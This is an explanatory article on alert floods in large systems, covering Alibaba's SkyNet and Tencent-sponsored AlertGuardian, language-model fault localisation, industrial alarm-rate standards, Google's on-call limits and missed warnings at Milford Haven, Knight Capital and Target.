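After the cable failure, Alibaba built SkyNet to combine alerts from all these tools. It first converts every alert to a common format with a time, a location and a type. System logs are the hardest to convert because they contain thousands of kinds of message. SkyNet removes the parts that vary, such as addresses and numbers, and matches the remaining words to templates. Engineers spent several months assigning types to the most important templates.

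SkyNet also merges repeated alerts, ignores occasional packet loss and keeps some alerts only if another tool supports them. For example, a sudden fall in traffic is often harmless, but it may indicate a fault if packets are also being lost. These steps typically cut about 100,000 alerts an hour to fewer than 10,000, or to fewer than 50,000 in extreme conditions.

SkyNet then places each alert on a tree of locations, which branches from regions to cities, sites, clusters and devices. Alerts expire after five minutes. Some old devices take two minutes to deliver an alert, and heavy load or transmission errors can increase the delay to four. If alerts expired much sooner, the first ones could be gone before related ones arrived. Keeping them longer would link more unrelated alerts.

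At each location, SkyNet counts the types of alert, rather than individual alerts, from that location and everything below it on the tree, as long as the devices involved are connected. If a faulty probe reports that 500 devices are down, that counts as one type.

The types fall into three classes. Failure alerts, such as packet loss, mean that the network is definitely misbehaving. Abnormal alerts, such as a jump in traffic, may be harmless. Root-cause alerts identify something broken, such as a device or a link. According to the paper's text, SkyNet declares an incident when a location has any of the following:

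- two failure alerts;
- one failure alert and two others;
- five alerts of any class.

The paper's pseudocode is stricter than its text. It requires *more than* two failure alerts, more than one failure alert with more than three alerts in total, or more than five alerts of any class. The text is more likely to describe the live system, because it matches the production setting listed in the evaluation.

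The incident report gives each type of alert its own line. In the paper's example, one line covers 680 alerts about inaccessible devices and another shows a single congestion alert. An operator can therefore see the kind of alert that was lost in the flood of alerts during the cable failure.

### Ranking incidents by severity

The last step scores each incident so that operators can deal with the most serious one first. Operators had previously worked on an incident with many alerts while another, with fewer alerts, affected more important customers. SkyNet's score is

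severity = impact × time factor

The impact depends on the share of links that are broken or overloaded and on the number and importance of the customers who use them. Its minimum is 1. The time factor grows with the incident's duration:

time factor = log(duration + s) / log(1/packet loss rate)

Here, s is a term between 0 and 1 that depends on the number of important customers. SkyNet makes a similar calculation from the share of traffic that exceeds its agreed limits, and uses whichever result is larger.

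Operators receive only incidents that score at least about 10, which cuts the number almost a hundredfold, to fewer than one a day. Yang and colleagues intend the time factor to ensure that every incident eventually gets attention, but the logarithm grows too slowly for that. If packet loss determines the time factor and duration is in seconds, an incident with an impact of 1 and 50% packet loss reaches a score of 10 after about 17 minutes. With 10% packet loss, it would take more than 300 years. A mild fault that affects no important customers could therefore stay hidden indefinitely.

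### How well SkyNet works

In Alibaba's tests, when SkyNet counted alerts of the same type from different places separately, 70% of the incidents it declared were false positives, compared with less than 20% when it counted each type once. Disabling any of the three thresholds made it miss failures. Removing data sources also made it miss more failures but barely changed the number of false positives.

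SkyNet missed no failures with its production settings. However, Alibaba chose those settings using a small number of its own past failures, which weakens this result. SkyNet helped operators with about ten failures over nine months. A system that misses a quarter of all failures would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

The paper describes the improvement in repair times in several ways. According to the abstract, SkyNet reduced the time to mitigation for over 80% of network failures. According to the introduction, the average mitigation time for severe failures fell by 80%. The evaluation gives actual figures, but for the median and the maximum:

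| Time to mitigation | Before SkyNet | With SkyNet | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 736 seconds | 147 seconds | 80% |
| Maximum | 14,028 seconds | 1,920 seconds | 86% |

These figures come from different failures in different periods, so other improvements may explain part of the change. A second cable failure offers a closer comparison, because SkyNet grouped its alerts into one incident and identified the data centre's entrance as the likely location. Operators resolved the incident in minutes instead of hours.

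### AlertGuardian's artificial noise alert

SkyNet deals with bursts, but many systems produce a flood of alerts all the time. The company that Yu and colleagues studied has 200,000 alert rules, and over 70% of its systems average at least 200 alerts a minute. That is 288,000 a day for each system. (The study doesn't name the company, but Tencent sponsored the work and employs several of the researchers.)

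The AlertGuardian filter learns to recognize constant noise from an artificial alert that fires every minute. A real alert that fires in 1,400 of a day's 1,440 minutes overlaps with the artificial one 97% of the time, so it is probably noise. One that fires in only five minutes overlaps 0.3% of the time. Overlap alone wouldn't identify noise from a nightly restart, so the model also learns which real alerts occur together and which share attributes such as a rule name. It replaces the identifiers of individual program instances with a general label so that it can match the same alert across instances. The filter then discards alerts whose similarity to the artificial alert is at least 0.7.

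Across four systems, AlertGuardian removed an average of 94.8% of alerts. A much simpler rule, keeping only the alerts marked as most severe, removed about 84.5%, so AlertGuardian left about a third as many. On one gaming system, AlertGuardian cut 300,000 alerts a day to 15,000, which is still about ten a minute.

Yu and colleagues measured lost alerts by checking how many of the critical alerts named in incident reports the filter kept. They show the results only in a chart, but give an F1 score of 0.92 for the gaming system. With that score, the filter must have kept at least 85% of the critical alerts, and it could have lost as many as 15% if every alert it kept was critical. The test also excludes early signs of trouble that never appeared in an incident report.

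Filtering out constant alerts can hide real faults. If a fault lasts throughout the training period, its alert looks like noise. An alert with an overly sensitive threshold may also fire every minute for weeks, and the filter would then discard it even when a real fault occurs.

Fixing the alert rules that cause the noise is safer. AlertGuardian uses language models to propose rule changes, tests them on past alerts and sends them to engineers, who accepted 375 of the 1,174 changes.

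| Proposed change | Proposed | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a duplicate rule | 194 | 158 | 81% |
| Combine similar rules | 385 | 111 | 29% |
| Adjust a threshold | 310 | 76 | 25% |
| Add a time condition, such as a maintenance window | 285 | 30 | 11% |

Engineers readily removed duplicates, which carries little risk. They were much more cautious about silencing alerts at certain times, because workloads vary and a real fault can happen during a maintenance window. A few rules can cause much of the noise. On the gaming system, nearly 100 accepted changes eliminated over 50,000 false alerts a day.

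### When grouping merges or hides faults

If grouping software splits the alerts from one fault into several groups, engineers get extra notifications. If it combines alerts from two faults into one group, engineers may fix one fault and never notice the other, which is usually worse. How often each mistake happens depends on the evidence the software uses.

Grouping alerts by **time** works well when alerts from one fault arrive close together and little else is happening, which is unusual in a large network. In a typical week, Alibaba's network has 202 incidents that need an operator and 2,377 anomalies that software repairs. If these arrived at random, the chance of another incident within five minutes of any given incident would be about 10%, and the chance of either an incident or an anomaly would be 72%. Grouping by time alone would therefore often merge unrelated problems.

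The order of alerts does not reliably identify the cause. In one failure at Alibaba, a broken connection between routers triggered the first alert, and many packet-loss alerts followed. The log entry for the hardware error that helped cause the failure arrived several minutes later.

**Topology**, the map of how components connect, can separate faults that happen at the same time. When attackers flooded five locations with traffic, SkyNet created five incidents, and operators blocked the traffic at all five. But if one faulty update broke five sites, grouping alerts by location could lead five teams to each investigate it as a local problem. Grouping by location can also merge two independent faults at the same site.

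The dependency map also has to be accurate. *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024) describes a map of 610 Microsoft services built from service records and past links between incidents. A map based on past incidents can't show a dependency that has never caused an incident, and it goes out of date as services change.

Text similarity groups alerts with similar wording. It can separate alerts caused by the same fault, such as one about a drive's voltage and one about database connections, because they have few words in common. It can also group alerts from unrelated faults that produce the same standard message.

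**Learned co-occurrence** groups alerts that have often fired together. Suppose a disk alert fired in 20 past ten-minute windows, a database alert fired in 10, and both fired in 8. The disk alert was present in 80% of the database alert's windows, which suggests a link, but an alert that fires in every window would be present in 100% of them. To exclude such noise, Kuang and colleagues also divide the number of windows containing both alerts by the number containing either. The result is 8/22, or 36%, for the disk and database alerts. In a history of 4,000 windows, it would be 10/4,000, or 0.25%, for the constant alert and the database alert.

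Co-occurrence provides no evidence about an alert that has never fired before, and little about one that has fired once. Serious faults often produce rare alerts, so this method works worst when engineers need it most. It can also group alerts from two unrelated nightly jobs only because the jobs run at the same time.

Kuang and colleagues compared several methods, including their own system, COLA, on about 500,000 alerts from one cloud provider, using the last month for testing. The table shows averages across three datasets. Precision is the share of alert pairs grouped together that had the same cause, and recall is the share of pairs with the same cause that the method grouped together.

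| Method | Evidence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | Text | 19% | 40% |
| FP-Growth | Co-occurrence | 40% | 70% |
| iPACK | Co-occurrence, with noise removed | 65% | 63% |
| LiDAR | Text and topology | 66% | 59% |
| COLA without its language model | Co-occurrence and topology | 62% | 63% |
| COLA without topology | Co-occurrence and a language model | 87% | 87% |
| COLA | All of these | 91% | 92% |

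Counting pairs penalises methods that form large groups. If a group of ten contains one unrelated alert, nine of its 45 pairs are wrong, so its precision is 80%. Kuang and colleagues also had to rebuild some competing systems from published descriptions. Even so, no method without a language model exceeded 70% precision on any of the datasets. Topology added only a few percentage points to COLA, which Kuang and colleagues attribute partly to an incomplete map.

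Showing engineers only a sample of each group can also hide useful alerts. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of research on sorting alerts and bug reports, describes methods that select representative alerts from a storm. The congestion alert in Alibaba's cable failure was useful because it was unlike the others, so a sample of typical alerts could easily have left it out.

Suppression rules can also hide a second fault. If Alertmanager has muted the other alerts from an unreachable cluster and a disk there fails, nobody is notified until the connection returns. A safer rule mutes only the alerts that the first fault is expected to cause.

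### Language models as summarisers

A language model can use the wording of alerts and the documents that explain them, so it can link an alert about a drive's voltage to one about a database's connections even if the two have never fired together. COLA gives its model each alert's operating procedure, which lists possible causes and effects. The model helped mainly after it was trained on the provider's own labelled examples. With only instructions and two examples, COLA's precision and recall were both about 66%, little better than without the language model.

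COLA is also slow, averaging 7.4 seconds per pair of alerts even though it handles the easy pairs with statistics first. A storm of 500 alerts contains 124,750 pairs, which would take more than ten days to compare one at a time. A live system therefore has to merge repeated alerts first and compare many pairs in parallel.

Yang and colleagues decided against using language models in SkyNet, partly because of the volume of data. Alibaba's system logs alone grow by about 10 million entries every 15 minutes, so even a model that could read 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) would have room for only two tokens per entry. They also feared that a model would invent a plausible but wrong diagnosis and that operators would lose time following it.

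Yet Alibaba also runs BiAn, a system built on language models, in the same network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks*, explain how it avoids both problems. Ordinary monitoring software first selects the six most suspicious devices, and this shortlist includes the faulty one more than 98% of the time. BiAn then divides the reading among many small tasks:

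1. For each device, separate models summarise the alerts from each of 11 monitoring tools.
2. Other models check these summaries for seven kinds of problem, such as congestion.
3. Another model scores how likely each device is to be at fault.
4. If the scores are too close, BiAn considers the leading devices again, along with their connections and the order of events. It does this three times and averages the rankings.

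BiAn takes less than 30 seconds and costs about $0.18 per incident. It gives operators a ranked list with explanations, and they make the final decision.

In 357 past incidents, BiAn ranked the faulty device first 95.5% of the time. Simply choosing the device with the most alerts was correct 86.3% of the time. BiAn's accuracy fell below 90% on high-risk incidents, where many problems happen at once. The choice of model mattered little, as five large models from 2024 all scored between 93% and 96%. During live incidents, operators who used BiAn found the cause 20.5% faster on average, and 55.2% faster in high-risk incidents. Different operators worked with and without BiAn, so differences in skill may account for some of the speedup.

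BiAn's results don't refute the objections of SkyNet's developers, because BiAn relies on other software to narrow the problem first. It also assumes a single faulty device and doesn't yet handle link failures, so the cable failure would have been outside its scope. BiAn treats devices with earlier anomalies as more suspicious, although SkyNet's developers found the order of alerts unreliable. The order may still help as one clue among several when only a few devices remain.

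Familiar alerts may not need a language model. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which calling a model for every alert added considerable delay without improving the measured validity of the results. A separate safety check had to intervene in the model's output every time. The test used alerts that already had rules and reference records, so a model might still help with unfamiliar ones.

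The harm from a model's mistake depends on how the system uses its output. If BiAn ranks the wrong device first, an operator can check the second. But AlertGuardian's summariser sends no notification if its model classifies none of the alerts in a one-minute window as needing action. Yu and colleagues found that these classifications were correct 98.5% of the time. At one classification a minute, a 1.5% error rate would mean about 22 errors a day. If one of those errors suppressed the alerts for a real fault, the on-call engineer would not be notified.

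## How many alarms a person can handle

AlertGuardian's filter still left one gaming system with about ten alerts a minute. Whether that is too many depends on how many the people on duty can handle. Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have had numerical limits since 1999, when the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published its guide, EEMUA 191. The formal standards ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682, an international standard that builds on it, set similar limits. The best-known limit in software, Google's, counts incidents instead of alarms.

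### What qualifies as an alarm

ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal to an operator about a fault or abnormal condition that requires a response. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2015) uses this requirement to separate correct alarms from nuisance alarms, which operators could ignore without harm. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the current edition of EEMUA 191, also distinguishes alarms from events, prompts and other notices. The closest equivalent in software is a page to an on-call engineer.

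Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response, and that operators should have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. Some accurate alarms don't leave enough time. If a tank overflows five minutes after its alarm sounds, and an operator needs ten minutes to reach the valve, the plant needs an earlier alarm or an automatic shut-off.

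Plants apply these principles through rationalisation, in which a team reviews each alarm and documents the reason for it. The record gives the alarm's cause, its consequence, the operator's action and its priority. A record for a software alert might look like this:

- cause: the program that processes orders has stopped or fallen behind;
- consequence: customers wait more than half an hour for confirmation;
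- action: restart the program, or add capacity if it is still running;
- priority: high, because the delay affects customers within minutes.

If the team can't name an action, the notice shouldn't be an alarm. The standards also suggest a mix of about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high priority, because a "high" label doesn't help an operator choose between alarms if most of them have it.

Each alarm once needed its own hardware, which was expensive, so a process unit had only about 30 to 50 alarms, and engineers justified each one carefully. Now an engineer can add an alarm by typing in a threshold. Wang and colleagues examined a generating unit with alarms on 1,942 variables at a Chinese power station.

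### The limits on alarm rates

IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a group within the Institution of Chemical Engineers, combines the limits from all three documents. These are the main ones:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
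| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms (active for about a day or more) | Under 5 | Over 20 |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | Under 1% | Over 5% |

An alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five. If an operator receives 4, 12, 9, 6 and 4 alarms in successive ten-minute periods, the flood starts in the second period and ends in the fifth. With a single threshold of ten, a rate hovering around ten would count as a series of short floods.

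The average alarm rate can meet its target even when alarms arrive too fast for a person to handle. One alarm every ten minutes makes 144 a day, and the daily average would be the same if all 144 arrived within ten minutes. That burst would exceed the limit of ten alarms in any ten minutes but not the limit on time in flood, because ten minutes is only 0.7% of a day. Over a 30-day month, that second limit allows about seven hours of flood.

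Many plants miss the targets by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues cite Bransby and Jenkinson's survey of 15 plants, which found averages of 2 to 33 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation and peaks of 72 to 625 during upsets. Most of those figures cover a whole plant, so each operator may have received fewer. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, reports a lower average of 2.3 from a study of 37 individual consoles.

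The Chinese generating unit averaged 119 alarms per ten minutes in March 2014 and never had fewer than 19. If one operator had received them all, the whole month would have been a single flood. Some of the alarms were chattering, which is what plant engineers call flapping. One of them, based on readings from 54 temperature sensors, went off 105 times in an hour and never stayed on for more than two seconds. Requiring the condition to last three seconds before the alarm went off would have removed all 105.

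### Where the limits come from

The IChemE Safety Centre explains the target of one alarm per ten minutes by the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. In practice, an operator can deal with one alarm while waiting for the process to recover from another, and many alarms take less than ten minutes. If every alarm occupied the operator for the full ten minutes, the target would be too high, because it would leave no time for other work. Alarms arriving at random would also create a backlog, since two or more would arrive in about 26% of ten-minute periods.

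Emerson, which makes industrial control systems, says the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies whose staff sat on the committees. They are a reasonable starting point for a plant, but they don't come from measurements of how many alarms a person can handle.

Researchers at Louisiana State University later measured how alarm rates affect response times, in work for an industry group, the Center for Operator Performance. In the first experiment, which Chemical Processing describes, students handled alarms on a simulated pipeline. They responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but significantly more slowly at 20.

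The second experiment used 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators, who worked through hour-long simulations at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Buddaraju found that response times differed significantly between the rates of 25 and 30 (*Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, 2011). The operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when a queue began to form. If they spent all of that time working on the alarms, the lowest rate gave them just under five minutes of work in every ten, and the highest gave them about 13. They kept up with the more important alarms by spending less time on the rest.

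Chemical Processing concludes that the standards are conservative. The experiments support this conclusion only for short bursts of simple alarms, because the operators had no other duties and no test lasted longer than an hour. A real alarm may also take far more than 26 seconds to diagnose. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room operators* (2015), a journal article on the student experiment, recommends no more than one alarm a minute. That limit is ten times the standards' target for the long-term average but matches their threshold for a flood. The flood threshold therefore has some experimental support, but the target for the long-term average is still based mostly on judgement.

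### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE reports that staff had faced a barrage of alarms in the five hours before the explosion. During the upset, a control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open.

In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. If they split the alarms equally, each had about 128 every ten minutes, nearly 13 times the flood threshold. Even at the 19 seconds per alarm that professionals later achieved in the simulator, two people could have handled only about 68 of the 275.

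The operators therefore had to ignore about three-quarters of the alarms, and they could hardly choose which ones without reading them. Chemical Engineering, another trade magazine, points out that once alarms exceed an operator's capacity, managers can't be sure the operator is ignoring the right ones. Average alarm rates and similar statistics can't give them that assurance.

Too many alarms were only part of the problem. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the case, also lists:

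- the false valve reading and poor maintenance of instruments;
- a change to the plant that nobody had assessed for its possible consequences;
- control-room displays that gave no overview of the process;
- attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but the valve would still have appeared open. A display that compared the flow into and out of that part of the plant might have shown them that it wasn't. The preceding five hours offered a much better chance to prevent the accident than the last eleven minutes did, although the 275 alarms in those final minutes have become the best-known fact about it.

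Alarm rates can be this high over a whole shift, not only in the minutes before a disaster. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes an incident after which investigators at the oil company Esso counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, an average of about 12 a minute.

### Google's limit of two incidents per shift

Google's *Being On-Call* sets a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour shift. It counts alerts and events that share a root cause as one incident. Finding the cause, repairing the fault, writing a postmortem and fixing the underlying bugs take an average of six hours per incident, so two incidents fill the shift. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* applies the same maximum to shifts as short as eight hours, where some of the follow-up has to wait until the shift is over.

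If incidents arrive independently, a team that averages two per shift will exceed the maximum of two in about a third of its shifts. To keep such shifts to 1%, the average has to be about 0.43, and at that rate 65% of shifts have no incidents. This agrees with Google's advice that the median should probably be zero.

The plant standards allow far more alarms than Google's limit, since one every ten minutes adds up to 72 in a 12-hour shift, but the two limits count different things. A plant operator is already at the console and may only need to make a small adjustment. A page can wake an engineer who then has to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, and Google's six hours include work that a plant would probably give to someone else.

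Google's limit also works only if related alerts are grouped, because one incident can cause hundreds of pages. Google therefore tells teams to adjust noisy rules until they produce roughly one alert per incident. SkyNet's output is manageable by that standard, at fewer than one incident a day.

Even well-designed alerts can exceed the limit if one person covers several services. The one-hour burn-rate rule can send up to 50 pages in 30 days for a service that still meets its reliability target. Over the 60 shifts in that period, this averages at most 0.83 pages per shift for one service and 2.5 for three.

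Too few incidents are also a problem, because engineers lose touch with the system and discover gaps in their knowledge only when it fails. Google wants each engineer to be on call at least once or twice a quarter, and it also runs practice exercises. A lower alert load therefore doesn't justify continually reducing each person's time on call.

### Measures of alert quality

Load limits don't show whether the alerts are any good. Teams can use several measures for that, but each can improve without the alerts getting better:

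| Measure | Meaning | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of alerts that correspond to a real problem | The result depends on who judges, and on how the team counts alerts without a verdict |
| Share acted on | Share of alerts after which someone took action | Restarting a healthy server counts as action |
| Time to acknowledge | Time from the page until someone accepts responsibility | People can acknowledge a page without reading it, and a script can do it instantly |
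| Repeats | How often the same rule fires again, for example within a week | Merging ten alerts into one lowers the count even if the fault remains |
| Night pages | Pages that arrive when the responder would normally be asleep | Holding pages until morning lowers the count but prolongs outages |
| Missed incidents | Incidents whose early signs no monitor reported | The count falls if the team records fewer incidents |

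Deleting every alert would eliminate repeats and night pages, and only the count of missed incidents would get worse. The plant standards' limit on the ten most frequent alarms' share of the total has a similar weakness. That share falls if engineers fix those ten alarms, but it also falls if the other alarms go off more often.

The share of alarms acted on is a tempting measure because software can record it automatically. Ganatra and colleagues used a similar measure at Microsoft, counting an incident as a false alarm if a monitor had raised it and no engineer investigated. They called a monitor non-actionable if engineers investigated fewer than 10% of its incidents. More than 60% of services had monitors that generally produced actionable incidents, but at a few services over half the monitors needed to be changed or removed.

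This rule is an easy way to find monitors worth reviewing, but an uninvestigated alert isn't always false. The engineer may already be working on the same fault because of another alert, or be too busy with a worse fault. The fault may also have cleared before anyone looked. Conversely, an engineer can spend an hour investigating a false alert.

A monitor can be valuable even if engineers investigate few of its incidents. Suppose a monitor raises 100 incidents, engineers investigate five, and all five are serious outages that nothing else detected. The rule would call the monitor non-actionable, although a better threshold might keep those five incidents and remove most of the rest. If engineers have stopped looking at a monitor because it is noisy, they also miss the real faults it reports, which lowers its investigation rate further.

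The rule can also misjudge a monitor that has had few incidents. If engineers typically investigate 30% of a monitor's incidents, there is a 17% chance that they investigate none of the first five. A team could require a minimum number of incidents before applying the rule.

A more direct check is to examine a random sample of the alerts that nobody investigated. If none of 20 is real, the share of real alerts among those not investigated could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If none of 60 is real, the upper limit falls to about 5%. Reviewing these alerts takes time, so it makes most sense for monitors that the team is thinking of deleting.

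### A review of five alert rules

The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily, because fixing a few of them can remove much of the load. The same approach works for software. Suppose an online shop's on-call team reviews five rules after 30 days and ranks them by how many pages they sent. The fourth column counts the problems that no other rule had reported earlier.

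| Alert rule | Pages | Needed action | Reported first by this rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor use above 80% on any server | 140 | 2 | 0 | Delete |
| Oldest order in the queue has waited ten minutes | 40 | 10 | 9 | Change |
| Disk more than 90% full | 30 | 3 | 3 | Change to a ticket |
| Failed checkouts are using the error budget too fast | 6 | 5 | 4 | Keep |
| No successful backup for 24 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keep and test |

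The team received 216 pages in 60 shifts, or 3.6 per shift, and only 9% needed action.

The alert on processor use caused 65% of the pages. At ten minutes each, these pages took about 23 hours of engineers' time. Other rules had already reported both of the real problems, but two cases are not much evidence, so the team searches a year of records for a fault that only this alert detected. It finds none and deletes the alert, but keeps recording processor use for diagnosis.

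The order queue rule is noisy but valuable. Of its 30 unnecessary pages, 26 came from a batch of orders that arrives at 02:00 every night and sometimes takes up to 25 minutes to clear. The team raises the limit to 30 minutes between 02:00 and 03:00 rather than muting the rule, which would hide a real failure. The higher limit removes the 26 pages, but a real fault in that hour may go unreported for 20 minutes longer.

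The disk rule paged repeatedly about three disks whose use hovered around 90%. All three needed attention but would have taken days to fill, so the team replaces the pages with one ticket per disk. It also adds a rule that pages when a disk is likely to fill within four hours. That rule would not have fired that month.

**Failed checkouts** directly affect customers, and five of the six pages needed action. The team leaves this rule alone.

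The backup rule would come last in any ranking based on the month's records, but it takes up no one's attention while silent and protects against a rare, severe loss. The team makes a test backup fail to confirm that the alert still works.

Microsoft's 10% rule would have been a poor substitute for this review. If engineers had investigated only the pages that needed action, Microsoft's rule would have flagged the processor rule, at 1.4%, but not the disk rule, at exactly 10%. Engineers couldn't have applied it to the backup rule.

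The IChemE Safety Centre recommends estimating the effect of proposed changes by applying them to the past month or year of alarms. Here, the new rules would have sent 20 pages, or one every three shifts, and 15 of them (75%) would have needed action. The 75% is probably optimistic because the team chose the changes using the same month of data, so the team repeats the calculation a month later.

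The team also reads the month's customer complaints, because the alert records can't show what all five rules missed. It finds that the shop charged some cards twice, a fault that caused no failed checkouts and no delay in the queue. It adds a rule that compares the number of charges with the number of orders. Even if the new rule paged someone once a day, the total would stay below one page per shift.

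## Warnings that fired and were not acted on

A team that receives well under one page per shift can still fail to act on an important one, so alert fatigue, a common explanation, doesn't account for every missed warning. A warning can fail in at least five ways after it fires, and they need different remedies.

| What went wrong | Sign in the records | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen | Nobody opened or acknowledged the warning | Send it to a named person, and to someone else if that person doesn't answer |
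| Not believed | Someone looked at it and judged it false or harmless | Fewer false alarms, or more detail in each warning |
| Seen by someone without authority | Someone noticed the problem but could not stop it, and it did not reach those who could | A named person with the power to stop the activity |
| Silenced | Someone had turned off the alert or the automatic response to it | A reason and an end date for every silenced alert |
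| Accepted as normal | People knew about the problem and carried on because nothing bad had happened yet | A limit, set in advance, at which work stops |

Alert fatigue can lead people to overlook, disbelieve or silence a warning. It has little to do with whether the person who reads a warning has the authority to act on it.

### How false alarms affect response

Much of the research on alarm fatigue comes from hospitals, where monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or blood oxygen leaves a set range. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites studies in which 86% to 99.5% of these alarms were false. It also cites 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day in intensive care, so a nurse with two patients would hear one every two to five minutes. Some nurses ignored alarms or turned them off, and US health authorities have attributed deaths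 to alarm fatigue.

*Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research with very different figures. It found 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, of which 70.8% were valid and only 15.3% false. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* describes "nonactionable" alarms, which report the patient's condition correctly but need no response, such as one for a brief dip in blood oxygen. One study might count these as false and another as valid. For a nurse deciding whether to interrupt other work, the share of alarms that need action matters more than the share that are correct.

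None of these figures shows how much response falls as false alarms rise. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites a finding that fatigue increases as the share of false alarms goes from 30% to 70%, but more fatigue does not necessarily mean fewer responses. Filming nurses gives more direct evidence. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) combined video with a questionnaire in a neonatal unit. But wards and alarms differ in many ways besides the false-alarm rate, so a clean test would change only that rate and record every response.

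Laboratory researchers describe a pattern called probability matching, in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be real. Suppose 20 of 100 alarms are real and all 100 look alike. A person who expects 20% to be real and follows this pattern responds to 20 alarms, and on average catches four real ones and misses 16.

Matching is never the cheapest strategy in a case like this. Let r be the share of alarms that are real, L the loss from missing a real one, and p the share that the person checks. If each check costs 1, the average cost per alarm is

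p + (1 − p) × r × L

When r × L is greater than 1, every extra check lowers the cost, so the person should check every alarm. When it is less than 1, the person should check none. With 20 real alarms in 100, the total costs are:

| Loss from missing a real alarm | Check all | Match (check 20%) | Check none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 820 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 52 | 40 |

In the second row, a well-rested person is right to ignore every alarm. A low response rate alone is therefore weak evidence of fatigue, and rest or reminders wouldn't help if the alarm isn't worth checking.

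A simple cry-wolf explanation, in which each false alarm makes the next response a little less likely, also leaves out workload. In the pipeline experiments in the previous section, students slowed down only at 20 alarms in ten minutes. Those experiments varied the number of alarms rather than the share that were false, so they can't rule out a cry-wolf effect. But they suggest that a moderate number of alarms isn't enough to slow people down, at least for an hour or so.

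An investigator who blames alert fatigue for a particular failure would ideally show that people used to respond to this kind of alert, that most of the alerts proved unnecessary, and that responses then declined. None of the five accounts below includes such a record.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at the US stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock markets in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

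*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) findings on a software failure at Knight. Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. When customers' orders arrived there with that setting, Power Peg started and kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled.

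An internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of employees between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30. The emails named the order-routing system and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't review them when they arrived.

Years of useless messages could have taught Knight's staff to ignore the emails, but the SEC gives no figures for earlier ones. Unclear responsibility is a better-supported explanation, because the emails went to a group and no procedure made anyone responsible for acting on them. The wording probably also made the emails easier to dismiss, since Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 and a message that it was disabled could easily have seemed reassuring.

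A second warning reached people with more authority. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limit, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also combined trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position came from.

Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run Power Peg too.

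The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the disaster. That may be true, but an engineer would have had at most 89 minutes to make sense of an obscure message and find the server that the technician had missed. A rule to keep the system disconnected until someone had explained the error would have required much less insight. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.)

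### Target's malware alerts

In late 2013, thieves stole 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target, along with personal information about as many as 70 million customers. A malware detector that Target had recently bought from the security company FireEye raised an alert on 30 November, two days before the card data began to leave Target's network.

Bloomberg Businessweek (2014) reports that a monitoring team in Bangalore passed the alert to Target's security centre in Minneapolis, which didn't react. FireEye issued more alerts, each with its highest severity rating, as the thieves installed new versions of the malware. Target's antivirus software had also flagged suspicious behaviour on the same server. Target started its investigation only after the US Justice Department contacted it on 12 December.

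A Target spokeswoman said the company's team had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up" (*Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach*, a Reuters story published by NDTV). If so, the team saw the warning but didn't think it was serious.

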